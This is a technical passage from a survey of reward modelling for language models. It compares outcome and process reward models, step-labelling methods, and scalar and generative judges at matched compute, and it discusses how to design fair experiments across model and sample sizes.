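Matching judgements also has a weakness, because the step labels of one solution are not independent. If annotators stop at the first mistake, a ten-step solution can be labelled in only eleven ways, since the first mistake is at one of the ten steps or there is none. Its ten labels therefore carry at most 3.5 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for an outcome label. An outcome arm with 10.7 times as many solutions can easily have more information than the process arm, as well as 10.7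 times the training compute.

### Step labels from computation

Since PRM800K, most researchers have replaced the annotators with language models. The usual method, known from a system called Math-Shepherd, counts how many sampled continuations of a step, or rollouts, reach the right answer. Duan and colleagues estimate the cost of several methods from averages of 8.8 steps per solution and 1,920 tokens per response from a judge, a language model that reads the solution and looks for the first mistake. Dividing by the number of solutions gives the cost of each one:

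| Source of the labels | Tokens generated per solution |
|---|---|
| Check of the final answer | None |
| One response from a judge | 1,900 |
| Four responses from a judge | 7,700 |
| Eight rollouts from every step | 22,100 |
| Eight rollouts from every step and one judge response | 24,000 |

Rollouts use 11.5 times as many tokens as a single judge response, but the difference in compute also depends on the size of the models. The judge in this study, QwQ-32B, has 32 billion parameters. If a model with 7 billion parameters generates the rollouts, each of its tokens takes roughly a fifth of the compute of a judge token, so the rollouts take about 2.5 times as much compute as the judge response.

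Rollout labels are also noisy. One common rule accepts a step if any of its eight rollouts reaches the right answer. If a step contains an error that the model recovers from one time in ten, the rule accepts that step 57% of the time.

The damage shows on ProcessBench, which tests whether a reward model can find the first mistake in a solution. Its F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones. Duan and colleagues list several 7-billion-parameter models trained from the same Qwen family. One trained on 860,000 solutions with rollout labels scored 28.9, and one trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5. A third also started from 860,000 solutions but kept only the 60% on which the rollouts and a judge agreed, and scored 73.5. "Process supervision" therefore covers labels of very different quality. ProcessBench is a harsh test for rollout labels, though, because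 they estimate the chance of eventual success rather than whether a step is right.

Duan and colleagues' own method, ActPRM, uses active learning to reduce the number of judge responses it needs. Its process model has many output layers on a shared base, and each layer predicts whether a step is correct. A judge labels a solution only if, at some step up to the first predicted mistake, the average prediction is too close to 50% or the layers disagree too much. With labels for half of a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM reached an F1 of 67.3, the same score that ordinary training reached with labels for the whole pool.

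This saving is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers tried twelve pairs of thresholds and highlighted the one that worked best on ProcessBench, though most of the other pairs also did better than random selection. They later trained one model on 256,000 of the solutions ActPRM had kept and another on 256,000 random ones, using the same judge for both, and the selected data again gave the better result. A comparison of two objectives should therefore use active selection for both or for neither.

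The same paper shows how hard it is to say why one dataset is better. Training on the 100,000 solutions, each to a different problem, gave an F1 of 67.3, compared with 57.5 for PRM800K, which has many more samples but draws them from at most 12,000 problems. Duan and colleagues credit the variety of problems, but the datasets also differed in whether a language model or people labelled them and in which models wrote the solutions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety.

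### Cheaper labels and the choice of cost measure

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, do without rollouts almost entirely. They measure how much a step raises the probability that a language model gives to the right answer, compared with several plausible wrong ones:

$$r_i = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde A_m \mid q)}$$

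Here $q$ is the problem, $s_i$ the step, $A$ the right answer and $\tilde A_1$ to $\tilde A_M$ the wrong ones. A step that doubles the probability of the right answer and halves the probability of each wrong one gets a reward of 1.39. Computing the reward requires only the model's probabilities for these answers, so the model generates hardly any text apart from the four wrong answers per problem.

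Lee, Hong and Lee labelled the same 80,000 solutions with this method and with eight rollouts per step. Their method generated 98% fewer tokens (a 50-fold reduction) but took only 84% less time (about sixfold), because processing input takes time even when the model generates nothing. A process model trained on their method's labels scored 34.6 on ProcessBench, against 27.7 for one trained on rollout labels. The experiment used a single base model with 4 billion parameters and did not test outcome labels, so it shows how to produce step labels with less compute but not whether they justify that compute.

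A study that compared outcome and process models suggests that the benefit of step labels can be small. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025) had a language model compare each step with a reference solution in a single response. Tree search, a relative of the rollout method, used 2.3 times as many tokens. The study then used outcome and process models built on Llama 3 8B to choose the best of 20 solutions. The outcome model got 79.7% of GSM8K problems right and the process model 80.0%. On 500 MATH problems the figures were 20.2% and 20.9%, both lower than the 23.4% for a majority vote.

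Some researchers go further and train process models without any step labels. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, use the implicit reward from DPO. It depends on log-probabilities, which add up over the tokens of a response, so it splits naturally into steps. If $q_t$ is the implicit reward for the first $t$ steps, then

$$q_t = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}, \qquad r_t = q_t - q_{t-1}$$

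where $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$. Training needs only outcome labels, and Yuan and colleagues prove that $q_t$ is a kind of average, weighted towards the best cases, of the outcome rewards that the reference model could still reach from step $t$.

Yuan and colleagues trained such models on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems. At the same total compute for labelling and training, their models picked better solutions than their own version of Math-Shepherd. The size of the saving again depends on the unit. They calculate that collecting rollout labels takes 38.8 times as much compute as training an outcome model, but in their abstract they describe the saving as "less than 1/38 of the training data". Using the model can also take twice as much compute, since the reference model has to run too, although they found that some base models do nearly as well without it.

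This comparison changes both the labels and the form of the reward. Yuan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the labels by training their own model further on Math-Shepherd's step labels, which did not improve it. Those labels came from rollouts and were noisy, so human step labels might still have helped.

*FreePRM* (2025) also uses outcome labels alone. It assumes that every step of a successful solution is correct and every step of a failed one is incorrect, and gives the model a third option to absorb the resulting errors. It reports an F1 of 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 for a "fully supervised baseline". Duan and colleagues list the same 28.9 for the model trained on rollout labels. If the baseline is that model, FreePRM outperformed training on noisy automatic labels but not training on human labels, which scored 56.5.

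### The same comparison outside maths

Most of this evidence comes from maths, where answers are easy to check. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained outcome and process models, in scalar and generative versions, under one protocol. In maths, the scalar process model did better than the scalar outcome model, in agreement with OpenAI's results. Across 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that includes law, health and history, the two scalar models performed about equally. The generative outcome model was the most reliable overall, and the generative process model was not competitive.

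Even with a shared protocol, the comparison between outcome and process models was unequal, in ways that differed by domain. The maths data came from PRM800K, which has human step labels and solutions that OpenAI had selected for a process model, and this may have held back the outcome model. In the other subjects, the outcome labels came from an answer key and the step labels from Llama 3.1 70B, which makes mistakes. The process models may have lost their advantage there because of the subjects or because of the poorer step labels. In a simulation on the maths data, Lee, Lee and colleagues found that the scalar process model was particularly sensitive to wrong step labels.

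The same filtering rule also left the generative arms with different amounts of data. A language model wrote a critique of each solution, and the researchers discarded critiques that contradicted the labels. An outcome critique has to match one label, while a process critique has to match the label for every step up to the first mistake. If each verdict agrees with its label 95% of the time, 60% of ten-step critiques survive, compared with 21% of thirty-step ones. The filter left 171,780 critiques for the outcome model and 94,156 for the process model, whose data then contained too few long solutions. Lee, Lee and colleagues attribute part of the process model's poor results to this shift in length.

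*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports a similar pattern. Its process models chose better solutions than its outcome models on MATH at every model size, but the step labels covered only maths. The smaller process model did better than the outcome model on coding problems and worse on graduate-level science questions, while the larger one did the opposite. All these studies use reward models to choose among finished solutions. A fair test of step rewards in reinforcement learning would also have to match the number of tokens that the policy generates.

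### How the step scores become one score

Best-of-N needs a single number for each solution, but a process model gives one for every step. Researchers commonly take the minimum, the product or the last of the step scores. The choice can reverse the order of two reward models. In this invented example, models A and B each score a correct solution with ten steps and a wrong one with three:

| Model | Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
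|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 0.95 for every step | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| A | Wrong | 0.90 for every step | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| B | Correct | 0.80 for one early step, 0.99 for the rest | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| B | Wrong | 0.85, 0.85, 0.995 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.995 |

Model A picks the correct solution under the minimum and the last score, and the wrong one under the product. Model B does the reverse. If most problems in a test set were like this one, A would win under two of the rules and B under the third. The product lowers A's score for the correct solution because of its length, since ten scores of 0.95 multiply to less than three of 0.90. The minimum has a milder bias against long solutions, which have more chances to get one low score by accident.

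In published tests the effect is smaller. Lightman and colleagues found that the product did better than the minimum when neutral steps counted as positive (78.2% against 77.6%), but worse when they counted as negative (77.4% against 77.8%). The four results span 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500. Lee, Lee and colleagues also found only marginal differences between the minimum, the average, the product and the last score.

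A difference of that size wouldn't overturn OpenAI's main result, but it is as large as the gaps Rizvi and colleagues found between outcome and process models on maths. They used the last score because earlier work had found that it performed best. An outcome model has no such choice of scoring rule, so trying several rules for a process model on the test problems gives it extra tuning.

The meaning of the labels should determine the rule for combining step scores. OpenAI's model estimates the probability that each step is correct, so the product of its scores estimates the probability that all of them are correct. DeepMind's labels record whether all the steps so far are correct, so the last score already covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count an early mistake several times.

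The rule for combining step scores into a solution score can determine whether a model counts as a process model. In the data of Lee, Lee and colleagues, the last step's label is the outcome label, so a process model scored only by its last step is an outcome model with additional training on the earlier steps. Yuan and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest step reward. Their step rewards add up to exactly the outcome reward, so if they had summed the rewards instead, the same trained weights would have ranked solutions as an outcome model does.

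## Scalar against generative reward models at equal compute

A generative reward model that reasons before its verdict usually uses more compute per judgement than a scalar model of the same size. If it also judges better, the reasoning itself may be the cause, or a scalar model might have improved as much with the same extra compute. Training both models on the same labels doesn't show which explanation is right. A fair comparison also has to count the compute each model uses for training and scoring, and give the scalar model a sensible way to use the difference.

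### What one judgement costs

Two rules of thumb are enough for a rough count. Running a language model takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token it reads or writes, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because calculating how to change the weights costs about twice as much as the forward pass. For a model with $P$ parameters and $T$ tokens,

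$$C_{\text{scoring}} \approx 2PT \qquad\qquad C_{\text{training}} \approx 6PT$$

Both formulas leave out part of the attention mechanism. That part uses more compute per token as the text gets longer, but the amount is small at the lengths considered here.

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters judges two 500-token responses to a 500-token prompt. A scalar model processes the prompt once with each response, for a total of 2,000 tokens, which takes $2 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 2{,}000 = 3.2\times10^{13}$ FLOP. A generative model processes the prompt and both responses together, then writes a verdict. If the verdict is 1,000 tokens long, the total is 2,500 tokens and $4.0\times10^{13}$ FLOP, 25% more than the scalar model.

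The difference in compute becomes large when developers average several sampled verdicts from the generative model. Generating sixteen verdicts after processing the prompt and responses once takes 17,500 tokens and $2.8\times10^{14}$ FLOP, almost nine times the scalar model's compute. Reprocessing the input for every verdict raises the total to $6.4\times10^{14}$ FLOP.

Many generative judges favour the response in a particular position. To guard against this, they also have to see each pair in both orders, which doubles the compute. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter judge called RewardAnything on JudgeBench, which mainly measures whether a judge can recognise correct answers. The judge was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second.

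Best-of-N widens the compute gap if the judge compares responses in pairs. A scalar model uses $2.6\times10^{14}$ FLOP to score 16 responses. A pairwise judge uses $6.0\times10^{14}$ FLOP for a knockout tournament of 15 comparisons, and $4.8\times10^{15}$ FLOP to compare all 120 pairs.

The compute gap between the two models is larger in training than in producing a single verdict. The scalar model uses $9.6\times10^{13}$ FLOP for one training pass over a pair. If the generative model is trained by GRPO with eight attempts per pair, it uses $1.5\times10^{14}$ FLOP to generate the attempts and $9.6\times10^{14}$ to train on them, since training processes the 1,500 input tokens with every attempt. The total is about twelve times the scalar model's compute for the same label.

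### Why time and money differ more than FLOP

A scalar model has the whole text from the start and can process its tokens in parallel. A generative model writes its verdict one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A 1,000-token verdict therefore needs 1,000 sequential passes through the network, and the chip has to fetch all the weights from memory for each pass.

Suppose a chip performs $4\times10^{14}$ operations and reads 3.2 terabytes of memory per second, and the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes. Scalar scoring then takes 0.08 seconds. Reading the weights from memory takes 0.005 seconds for each token written, so the verdict takes about 5 seconds. That is over 60 times as long as scalar scoring, for 25% more operations.

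A server can narrow this gap by generating many verdicts at once, because it then fetches the weights once for all of them. Sixteen verdicts on the same pair take little longer than one. This takes less server time per verdict but doesn't shorten the wait for each one. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) builds its judges on models that reason briefly or not at all, because ranking a policy's answers and scoring them during reinforcement learning both need quick results.

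Prices reflect the difference between reading and writing tokens. Wang and colleagues report that in September 2025 the model marketplace OpenRouter charged 1.8 cents per million tokens read by Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and 7.2 cents per million tokens written. The table applies this four-to-one ratio to the worked example, with scalar scoring billed as reading.

| How the model judges one pair | Tokens read | Tokens written | FLOP | Price relative to scalar |
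|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar scores | 2,000 | 0 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| One written verdict | 1,500 | 1,000 | 4.0 × 10¹³ | 2.8 |
| One verdict in each order | 3,000 | 2,000 | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 5.5 |
| 16 verdicts, input read once | 1,500 | 16,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 33 |

A study that matches FLOPs could therefore still let the generative reward model cost several times as much and take far longer. Whether to match FLOPs, price or time depends on what limits the user. Someone grading a dataset overnight cares about price, while time can matter in reinforcement learning, where a run may have to wait for every score before its next update.

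### Nvidia's scalar and generative models in RLBFF

Wang and colleagues report the compute used to train both kinds of model. They started with people's written feedback on pairs of responses. A language model turned each comment into principles with a yes or no answer, such as "clarity of expression: yes", and the researchers kept only the principles on which all the annotators of a response roughly agreed. They then trained a reward model to predict whether a response satisfies a given principle. Its reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No".

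The scalar version computes this in one forward pass. The generative version first reasons about the response and the principle, and learned to do so by GRPO. The researchers also trained a scalar Bradley-Terry model on preferences between similar responses. The costs are in hours on a node of eight Nvidia H100 chips:

| Reward model | Base model | Node-hours | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
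|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Scalar, principles | Llama 3.3 70B | 24 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Generative, principles | Qwen3 32B | 512 | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

The generative model took 21 times the compute of its scalar counterpart, although its base model has less than half the parameters. It is also slower to use, taking more than 10 seconds per task compared with less than 0.1 for the scalar model. It scored 2.6 points higher on RM-Bench and 5.1 higher on JudgeBench, both of which mostly test correctness.

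It lost 7.8 points on PrincipleBench, which the researchers built to test qualities besides correctness, such as relevance and the absence of repetition. They suggest that reasoning models, because they are trained on maths and code, reason mainly about whether an answer is correct. If so, the extra compute helps with some kinds of judgement and hurts with others, and which model scores higher depends on the benchmark. The base models also differ, so part of every gap in the table may come from the difference between Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 rather than from the reasoning.

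### The selection asymmetry

Because generative training took so much compute, Wang and colleagues used it only on the data setting that had worked best in the scalar runs. In those runs, they had tried three thresholds for how closely the annotators' principles must agree, which left 95,000, 33,000 or 11,000 training samples. The 33,000-sample set gave the best scores on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. A scalar model trained with helpfulness as the only principle did worse.

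This gives the scalar arm an advantage, because its reported score is the best of several tries on the same benchmarks and so probably includes some luck. The setting that suits scalar training also may not suit a model that reasons. The JudgeBench scores for the three thresholds were 72.3, 76.3 and 73.7, a range of 4 points, which is almost as large as the generative model's lead.

The comparison favours the generative arm in another way, because that arm reused a data threshold found in a search that isn't counted in its compute. Repeating the search over three thresholds with generative models would have taken about 1,500 node-hours at the reported rate, against about 72 with scalar models. The generative arm's 512 node-hours, compared with 24 for the scalar arm, therefore exclude the search for the data setting.

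The researchers trained scalar models on principles, on helpfulness alone and on preferences, but trained a new generative model only on principles. The generative model's 7.7-point lead over the Bradley-Terry model on RM-Bench therefore reflects both better labels and written reasoning. The scalar runs suggest that about 5 of those points come from the labels.

This problem arises in any study where one method needs much more compute than the other, so that experimenters can run one many times and the other perhaps only once. Giving each method the same number of runs would compare them on equal terms as methods, while matching total compute would suit a choice between pipelines. Here, matching compute would allow 21 scalar runs for every generative run. Either rule is defensible if the paper states it and the best run is chosen on data other than the final test set.

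### What a scalar arm could buy with the same outlay

In the worked example, an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes 16 verdicts uses $2.8\times10^{14}$ FLOP per pair. A scalar model with 70 billion parameters uses the same amount, so it is the fair model to compare with the judge. The scalar model needs more memory but returns its score sooner.

*RLBFF* indicates how strong a control a larger scalar model can be. Wang and colleagues trained their scalar model on Llama 3.1 8B, and it scored 72.5 on RM-Bench and 64.0 on JudgeBench. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 11 and 12 points higher, although its base also came from a later release. By that standard, a 5-point gain from 16 verdicts over a scalar model of the same size would be a poor use of the compute.

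The generative RewardAnything judge, with 8 billion parameters, scored 83.1 on RM-Bench, nearly matching the large scalar model, and 62.6 on JudgeBench, slightly below the small one. It was trained on different data and writes thousands of tokens per judgement, so these scores don't isolate the effect of reasoning, but they show that neither way of using compute wins on every benchmark.

Another control is an ensemble that averages the scores of eight scalar models with 8 billion parameters each, since running all eight takes the same $2.8\times10^{14}$ FLOP. Like averaging sampled verdicts, this reduces random error but doesn't remove mistakes that come from the shared labels. Training the ensemble takes eight times as much compute as training one scalar model, so it makes sense only if training takes little compute compared with scoring, or if training the generative arm also took a lot.

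The compute could also be spent on giving the reward model more answers to choose from. If the policy has 8 billion parameters, generating another 500-token answer and scoring it with the scalar model takes $2.4\times10^{13}$ FLOP. Instead of using 16 verdicts to choose between two answers, a developer could have a scalar model choose among twelve. The extra answers may include a correct one when the first two are both wrong, which judging those two more accurately can't fix.

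### Majority voting against written verification

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares a generative reward model with a majority vote, which samples many solutions to a problem and takes the most common final answer. The vote needs no reward model, so all its compute can go to generating solutions.

Let $S$ be the number of solutions, $V$ the number of written verifications of each one, and $\lambda$ the length of a verification divided by the length of a solution. The same model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, writes both, so the compute is proportional to

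$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B generated solutions to 128 problems from MATH. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on verifications written by GPT-4o, judged the solutions, and each solution's score was its average probability of "Yes" over its verifications. The researchers tried up to 256 solutions per problem and up to 32 verifications per solution. They set $\lambda = 2$ because they allowed 2,048 tokens for a verification and 1,024 for a solution.

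With 32 verifications per solution, the generative model matched majority voting using a quarter as many solutions. But by the formula, each of those solutions takes 65 times as much compute, so the generative model used about 16 times as much compute in total. When Singhi and colleagues plotted accuracy against total compute for every number of verifications, the generative model first matched majority voting at 8 times the compute. Majority voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, which let the generative model overtake it at larger budgets.

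The crossover moved with the model and the test:

| Solver and verifier | Test | Compute needed to match the vote | Gain over the vote, and compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8 times | 3.8% at 128 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16 times | Almost double at 256 times |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64 times | 5.4% at 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted only | MATH | 4 times | 1.7% at 64 times |
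| QwQ-32B, prompted only | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% at 16 times |

AIME problems are harder than most MATH problems, and QwQ-32B is trained to reason at length. Verification helped most on hard problems, where the most common answer is more likely to be wrong. The gains are small in absolute terms, since 3.8% of 128 problems is at most five.

The number of verifications should also depend on the compute budget. As compute $C$ grew, the best number of solutions rose in proportion to $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of verifications in proportion to $C^{0.39}$. Ten times the compute therefore requires about 3.7 times the solutions and 2.5 times the verifications. A study that always uses 32 verifications would put the generative reward model at a disadvantage at small budgets.

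The formula's simplifications matter most when $V$ is small. It uses length limits instead of measured lengths, and it leaves out the compute for training the verifier and for reading each solution. Reading a solution takes about as many FLOP as writing it, so with one verification the compute per solution is about 4 units, while the formula gives 3.

The same point applies to a scalar reward model of the policy's size, which would use about 2 units of FLOP per solution but take far less time than that figure suggests. Singhi and colleagues did not include one, so their result doesn't settle whether scalar or generative models make better use of compute. Majority voting also works only when matching answers can be counted. Since no two essays match exactly, a scalar model is the natural low-compute alternative to a generative one for such tasks.

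### ThinkPRM trades labels for compute

A generative model may still be the better choice if it saves labels that cost more than compute. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained ThinkPRM, a process reward model that writes out a check of every step. For training data, they had another language model write checks of solutions from PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of human step labels. They kept 1,000 checks whose verdicts matched the labels on every step, covering about 8,000 labels.

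The scalar process model used for comparison was trained from the same 14-billion-parameter base as ThinkPRM, on all of PRM800K, a reported 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher at finding mistakes in ProcessBench. When the models helped to choose among sampled answers, the policy did 8% better with ThinkPRM on physics questions, but that set has only 86 questions, so the difference is about seven of them. The policy did 4.5% better with ThinkPRM on programming problems, and on 100 problems from MATH, ThinkPRM was as good as the scalar model or better.

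ThinkPRM generates 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to check each solution. If the problem and solution total 700 tokens, it uses 2.4 to 8 times the scalar model's FLOP per solution and takes much longer. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge the overhead and argue that the performance justifies it. At an equal token budget, they compared ThinkPRM with the untrained base model acting as a judge, but not with the scalar model. They compared best-of-N results at equal numbers of solutions, the same design that made verification look better than it was in the experiment on majority voting.

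Spending less on labels and more on checks looks worthwhile at plausible prices. At the earlier assumed prices of $1 per labelled solution and $1 per million generated tokens, labelling 1,000 solutions instead of 98,000 saves $97,000, while each 3,000-token check costs 0.3 cents. The checks would use up the saving after about 32 million solutions, which is over 31,000 updates for a reinforcement-learning run that scores 1,024 solutions per update.

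The count of 8,000 somewhat understates the labels ThinkPRM needed. The researchers also used labels to reject bad checks, and solutions with no acceptable check were left out of the final set even though their labels had been used. The labels also improved the reward model. When the researchers required checks to agree only with the final answer, they had almost twice as many examples, but the reward model was clearly worse. Training on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000 improved ThinkPRM further, so a developer who already owns the labels has little reason to stop at 8,000.

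### Charging every generated token in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning studies often compare rewards after an equal number of updates. This favours a reward that needs extra generated text, because each of its updates may use ten times the compute of an update with a plain reward, and the comparison ignores the difference. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this changes the result.

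Plain GRPO rewards a solution based on its final answer and gives every token the same credit. The main alternative in the study cuts the solution at five points, estimates the chance of success at each cut from four rollouts, and credits each part with the change in that chance.

This adds 20 continuations to every solution. If the continuations average half the length of a solution, they add as much text as ten solutions, or 10/11 of the total, which agrees with the measured 91%.

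Singh and colleagues counted every token generated in training toward a single token budget, including continuations that the algorithm scored and discarded. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, the budget was 12.25 million tokens, enough for 50 updates with the step reward or 584 with plain GRPO.

At equal updates, the step reward led by 1.5 percentage points on held-out MATH problems. At equal tokens it was 14.3 points behind. Matching tokens overcorrects, however, because the computer generates continuations in large batches and never trains on them. The same number of tokens took 0.14 hours with the step reward and 0.43 hours with plain GRPO. The researchers therefore also compared the methods at equal training time. The table shows the step reward's accuracy minus plain GRPO's, in points, on twelve new random seeds:

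| Continuations from each cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

The size of the deficit depends on how long training lasts. In a separate study with longer solutions, Singh and colleagues trained with each reward for as long as plain GRPO took to use up its tokens. The version with four continuations scored 3.3 points below plain GRPO and the version with one scored 1.1 below, though the smaller gap could be due to chance. None of the four variants they tested beat plain GRPO.

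A reward can add training time even if it needs no extra text. The researchers replaced the continuations with a simple predictor of success, fitted to the policy's internal representations. One version finished 0.7 points ahead of plain GRPO at equal tokens. However, fitting the predictor increased training time by almost a quarter, and at equal time that version was 0.7 points behind.

Matching compute also doesn't correct for a poorly tuned baseline. On the 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model, choosing training problems of medium difficulty beat plain GRPO by 1.7 points at equal tokens. Doubling plain GRPO's learning rate raised its accuracy by 1.9 points, which matched that gain without selecting problems.

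All these policies had at most 4 billion parameters and were trained on maths problems with numerical answers. The step reward came from sampled continuations rather than a trained reward model, so the size of the loss doesn't carry over to scalar process models, which score solutions without generating text. Generative reward models do generate text, so the same accounting applies to them. A judge that writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens about each 380-token solution would produce 72% to 93% of all generated tokens.

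Scoring a solution with a reward model also takes compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides the FLOP of a GRPO run between generating solutions, updating the policy and running the reward model. In one of its settings, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters scored solutions from a policy with 3 billion. By the 2-FLOP rule, scoring a solution with the larger model takes 2.3 times as much compute as generating it with the smaller one.

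Updates took about 72% of the compute in the best runs with simple rule-based rewards and 44% in the best runs with the process model. Adding the compute used for reading, with the solutions and updates unchanged, would by itself lower the share from 72% to about 44%. The drop is therefore not evidence that process rewards require less learning, and Wilhelm and Kao warn against interpreting it that way.

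On 500 test problems, the best policy trained with the process model got 71.4% right, and the best one trained only on final answers got 70.8%. The difference is only three problems, and it comes from few random seeds and from choosing the best of several settings, so these runs give no clear reason to use the process model.

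## Varying model size and sample size to test a result

A matched comparison shows which training objective does better with one base model and one number of labels. The order can reverse with more labels or a larger model, however well the experimenters matched the two objectives. A stress test repeats the comparison at other model and sample sizes to find where the result holds.

### Two learning curves that cross

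A learning curve gives a model's error for each number of labels $n$ it could train on. Suppose objectives A and B have the curves

$$e_A(n) = 0.10 + \frac{3}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad e_B(n) = 0.16 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The constant is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, and the other term is the error from having too few. B's error falls faster than A's as labels are added, but it levels off at 16%, compared with 10% for A.

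| Labels | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 23.4% | 20.5% |
| 1,111 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 10,000 | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| 100,000 | 10.9% | 16.3% |

The curves cross where $2/\sqrt{n} = 0.06$, at about 1,111 labels. A paper that used 500 labels would correctly report a 3-point win for B, and one that used 10,000 would correctly report a 4-point win for A. A paper that averaged the errors at the two sample sizes would get 18.2% and 18.7%, and might conclude that the choice between A and B hardly matters.

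Curves like these can arise when one objective makes a stronger assumption than the other. The margin loss from Llama 2, for instance, treats each step on the annotators' scale as one unit of score. If that is roughly true, the model learns more from each label, which helps most when labels are scarce, but any error caused by the mismatch remains as labels accumulate.

The crossing point also depends on whether the study matches the number of labels or the amount spent on them. If A's labels cost twice as much as B's, equal spending gives A half as many, and the curves cross at a budget that buys about 2,900 of B's labels. For budgets that buy between 1,111 and about 2,900 of B's labels, A does better with equal numbers of labels, but B does better with equal spending.

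### A grid of model sizes and sample sizes

To find the model and sample sizes at which a ranking of objectives holds, an experimenter can train a reward model for every combination of objective, model size and sample size, which statisticians call a factorial design. Two objectives, three base models from one family (say 0.5, 2 and 8 billion parameters) and four sample sizes (1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 labels) make 24 combinations.

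The samples should be nested, so that a 4,000-label sample includes all of the 1,000-label sample, and both objectives should use the same samples. Otherwise a chance difference in prompts could look like an effect of sample size. Adding all of a prompt's pairs together is also safer than adding pairs one at a time, because pairs that share a prompt resemble each other. An unusual first batch can still distort the results for small samples, so repeating the comparison with the prompts in a second random order is a useful check.

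If compute is proportional to parameters times labels, training one objective at all 12 combinations of model size and sample size takes only 1.74 times the compute of the largest run alone. Tuning multiplies that compute, but it is hard to avoid because the best learning rate changes with model size and a small sample gives the optimiser few steps in each pass. An experimenter who fixes the learning rate and the number of passes may mistake a poor setting for a weak objective.

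The quantity to test is the interaction, meaning the change in the gap between the objectives from one size to another:

$$I = \big[e_A(n_2) - e_B(n_2)\big] - \big[e_A(n_1) - e_B(n_1)\big]$$

In the example, the gap changes by $I = -0.040 - 0.029 = -0.069$, or about 7 points, between 500 and 10,000 labels, although the average gap is only half a point. Interactions are harder to measure than gaps because they are noisier. If each error rate has independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the noise has a standard deviation of about $1.4s$ for a gap and $2s$ for an interaction.

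An accuracy gap that only shrinks is weaker evidence than one that reverses. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so two good models will score close together even if one makes twice as many mistakes. A reversal appears whether a study measures the difference in accuracy or the ratio of error rates.

### New items, repeated passes and repeated judgements

A larger training budget can go toward new items, more passes over the same labels, or more judgements of the same items. A sweep should vary one of these at a time, because they have different effects.

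Extra passes add optimiser steps but no information, which fits their lack of effect in the check by Gao and colleagues. Runs with the same number of steps can also use different numbers of labels if their batch sizes differ. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested batch sizes from 2,500 to 40,000 pairs for 256 steps each. Larger batches gave better reward models, which they attribute to more accurate estimates of the loss. But the run with the largest batches used about 10 million pairs and the run with the smallest only 640,000, so extra data could explain the improvement equally well.

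Judging a pair of responses several times makes its label more reliable. If each labeller picks the better response 75% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 84% of the time. A rule of thumb from learning theory is that $n$ labels, of which a share $p$ are wrong at random, are worth about $n(1-2p)^2$ correct ones. By this rule, a majority label from three judgements is worth 0.47 of a correct label, while three new pairs with one judgement each are worth 0.75 in total. Labelling new pairs is therefore the better use of three judgements, unless collecting the responses is expensive.

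More judgements per item can also change which objective performs better. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, Bradley-Terry models lost their lead over classifiers once more than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Averaging several judgements per item could bring a dataset's error rate below that level without adding items.

### Sweeps with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues' sweep, which their gold reward model made practical, set the pattern for later ones. For best-of-N, they trained reward models at every combination of size and amount of data. For reinforcement learning, which takes more compute, they varied the amount of data only for a reward model with 12 million parameters.

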